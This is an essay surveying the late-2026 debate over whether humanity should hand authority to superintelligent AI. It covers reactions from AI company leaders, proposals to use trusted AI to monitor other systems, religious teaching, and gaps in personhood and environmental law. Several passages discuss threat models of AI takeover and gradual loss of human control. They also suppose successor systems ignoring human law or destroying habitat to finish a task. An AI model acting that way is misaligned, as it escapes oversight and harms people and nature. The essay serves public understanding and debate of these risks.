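In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that once the machine is clearly safer, insisting on a human driver gets people killed.

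This dispute is about control. If AI governed the world, it would be the dominant intelligence on Earth, and so humanity's successor, even if nobody had died.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against the idea. On 22 November, days after an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said people should not accept a "handover" of society. He added that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he also called a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency "a terrible sales pitch", criticizing how the bargain sounds as much as the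 bargain itself.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating such tasks is often desirable but sometimes worth slowing or stopping, for example to protect jobs or to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can control. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

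Amodei's distinction fits most of the remarks that Mills had collected. When Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, he could have meant tasks like driving. The distinction fits less well with an older essay, in which he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he presented this economy as only one possibility and added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

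Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, says the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate governing from working. Ball explains why in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not the company's. If AI systems can do a company's research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money, and human managers only slow them down, the managers have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it even though each company has only automated some tasks. Ball thinks many people in AI expect this future but seldom say so. He told Mills that some of them think it is good and others do not.

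A few people openly propose a handover to AI. Torres describes *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which people willingly give power to AI systems they have come to trust. Torres objects that almost nobody wants this and that its supporters have not thought hard enough about how the transition would go.

Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This is meant to stop a machine from seizing power, but it does not stop people from giving power away. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision, but he did not say how much would be enough. According to the company's IPO filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

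The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any leading company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and staying in charge of it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Barak himself says people will lose control on the present path, and Mowshowitz objects that the plan requires limiting the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to do. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handover would be worse, except not building superintelligence.

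### What religious teaching and law would forbid

In his 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this kind of response to permit technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. On that reading, the encyclical opposes uploads and heavily modified humans as well as designed AI, which is more than any of the AI companies has ruled out. The encyclical is moral teaching and does not bind governments. Samuel finds it insufficient because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed the shape of human jaws. But nobody planned that change, and parents went on raising children much like themselves, so it is a poor precedent for designing a new species.

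The US states of Idaho and Utah barred AI from legal personhood in 2022 and 2024 respectively, which would prevent an AI system from owning land or suing in its own name. But companies are already legal persons, so these laws would not stop a company from buying a forest and letting an AI decide what to do with it.

The Idaho and Utah laws that deny legal personhood to AI also deny it to nature. Idaho's covers animals and "environmental elements", while Utah's covers plants, animals, land and bodies of water. New Zealand, by contrast, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act on its behalf. Those guardians could take an AI-run company to court as readily as a human-run one. Idaho and Utah have therefore given up a legal tool that might protect nature from humanity's successors.

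Other proposals go further. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress from Arizona, wants to ban artificial superintelligence. A ban would forbid the most capable designed successors but not necessarily modified humans. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball suggested agreements and incentives to discourage companies from building the most dangerous systems, limits on who may have information about AI, and perhaps nationalization. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that these measures could give a monopoly to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, which employs Ball.

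Ball argues that humans should stay in charge because they built civilization. Maryland Governor Wes Moore argues on religious grounds that in Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. Environmental critics have long blamed that passage for encouraging people to exploit nature. Neither man's argument depends on how well humans have looked after the Earth.

### The gap in environmental law

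No environmental law or treaty appears to address machine successors. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use, but this concerns the footprint of present systems, not how later ones would treat the environment. Campaign groups want the FCC to review orbital data centres, but that review would also leave out successors, covering instead the metal released when satellites burn up in the atmosphere and the light they reflect.

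Existing laws also assume that people are responsible for environmental damage. The American Endangered Species Act makes it illegal for any "person" to kill a protected animal, and defines the term to include companies and government bodies. This works while machines have owners, because a court can punish the owner. It is unclear whom a court could punish if a machine belonged to nobody, and denying AI legal personhood would not help. Wildlife treaties bind governments, so they would depend on governments willing to enforce them.

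The Paris Agreement aims to limit warming, but the pledges countries make under it concern greenhouse gases. Successors that ran on fusion could emit no carbon dioxide and meet every such pledge, but still warm the planet with their waste heat.

Lawmakers have little reason to write rules for a successor civilization, which does not exist and could ignore human law if it were powerful enough. Rules could have more effect now, while companies still decide how to train their models. Governments could require developers to test whether a model would destroy habitat to finish a task, and to publish the results. No government appears to require this.
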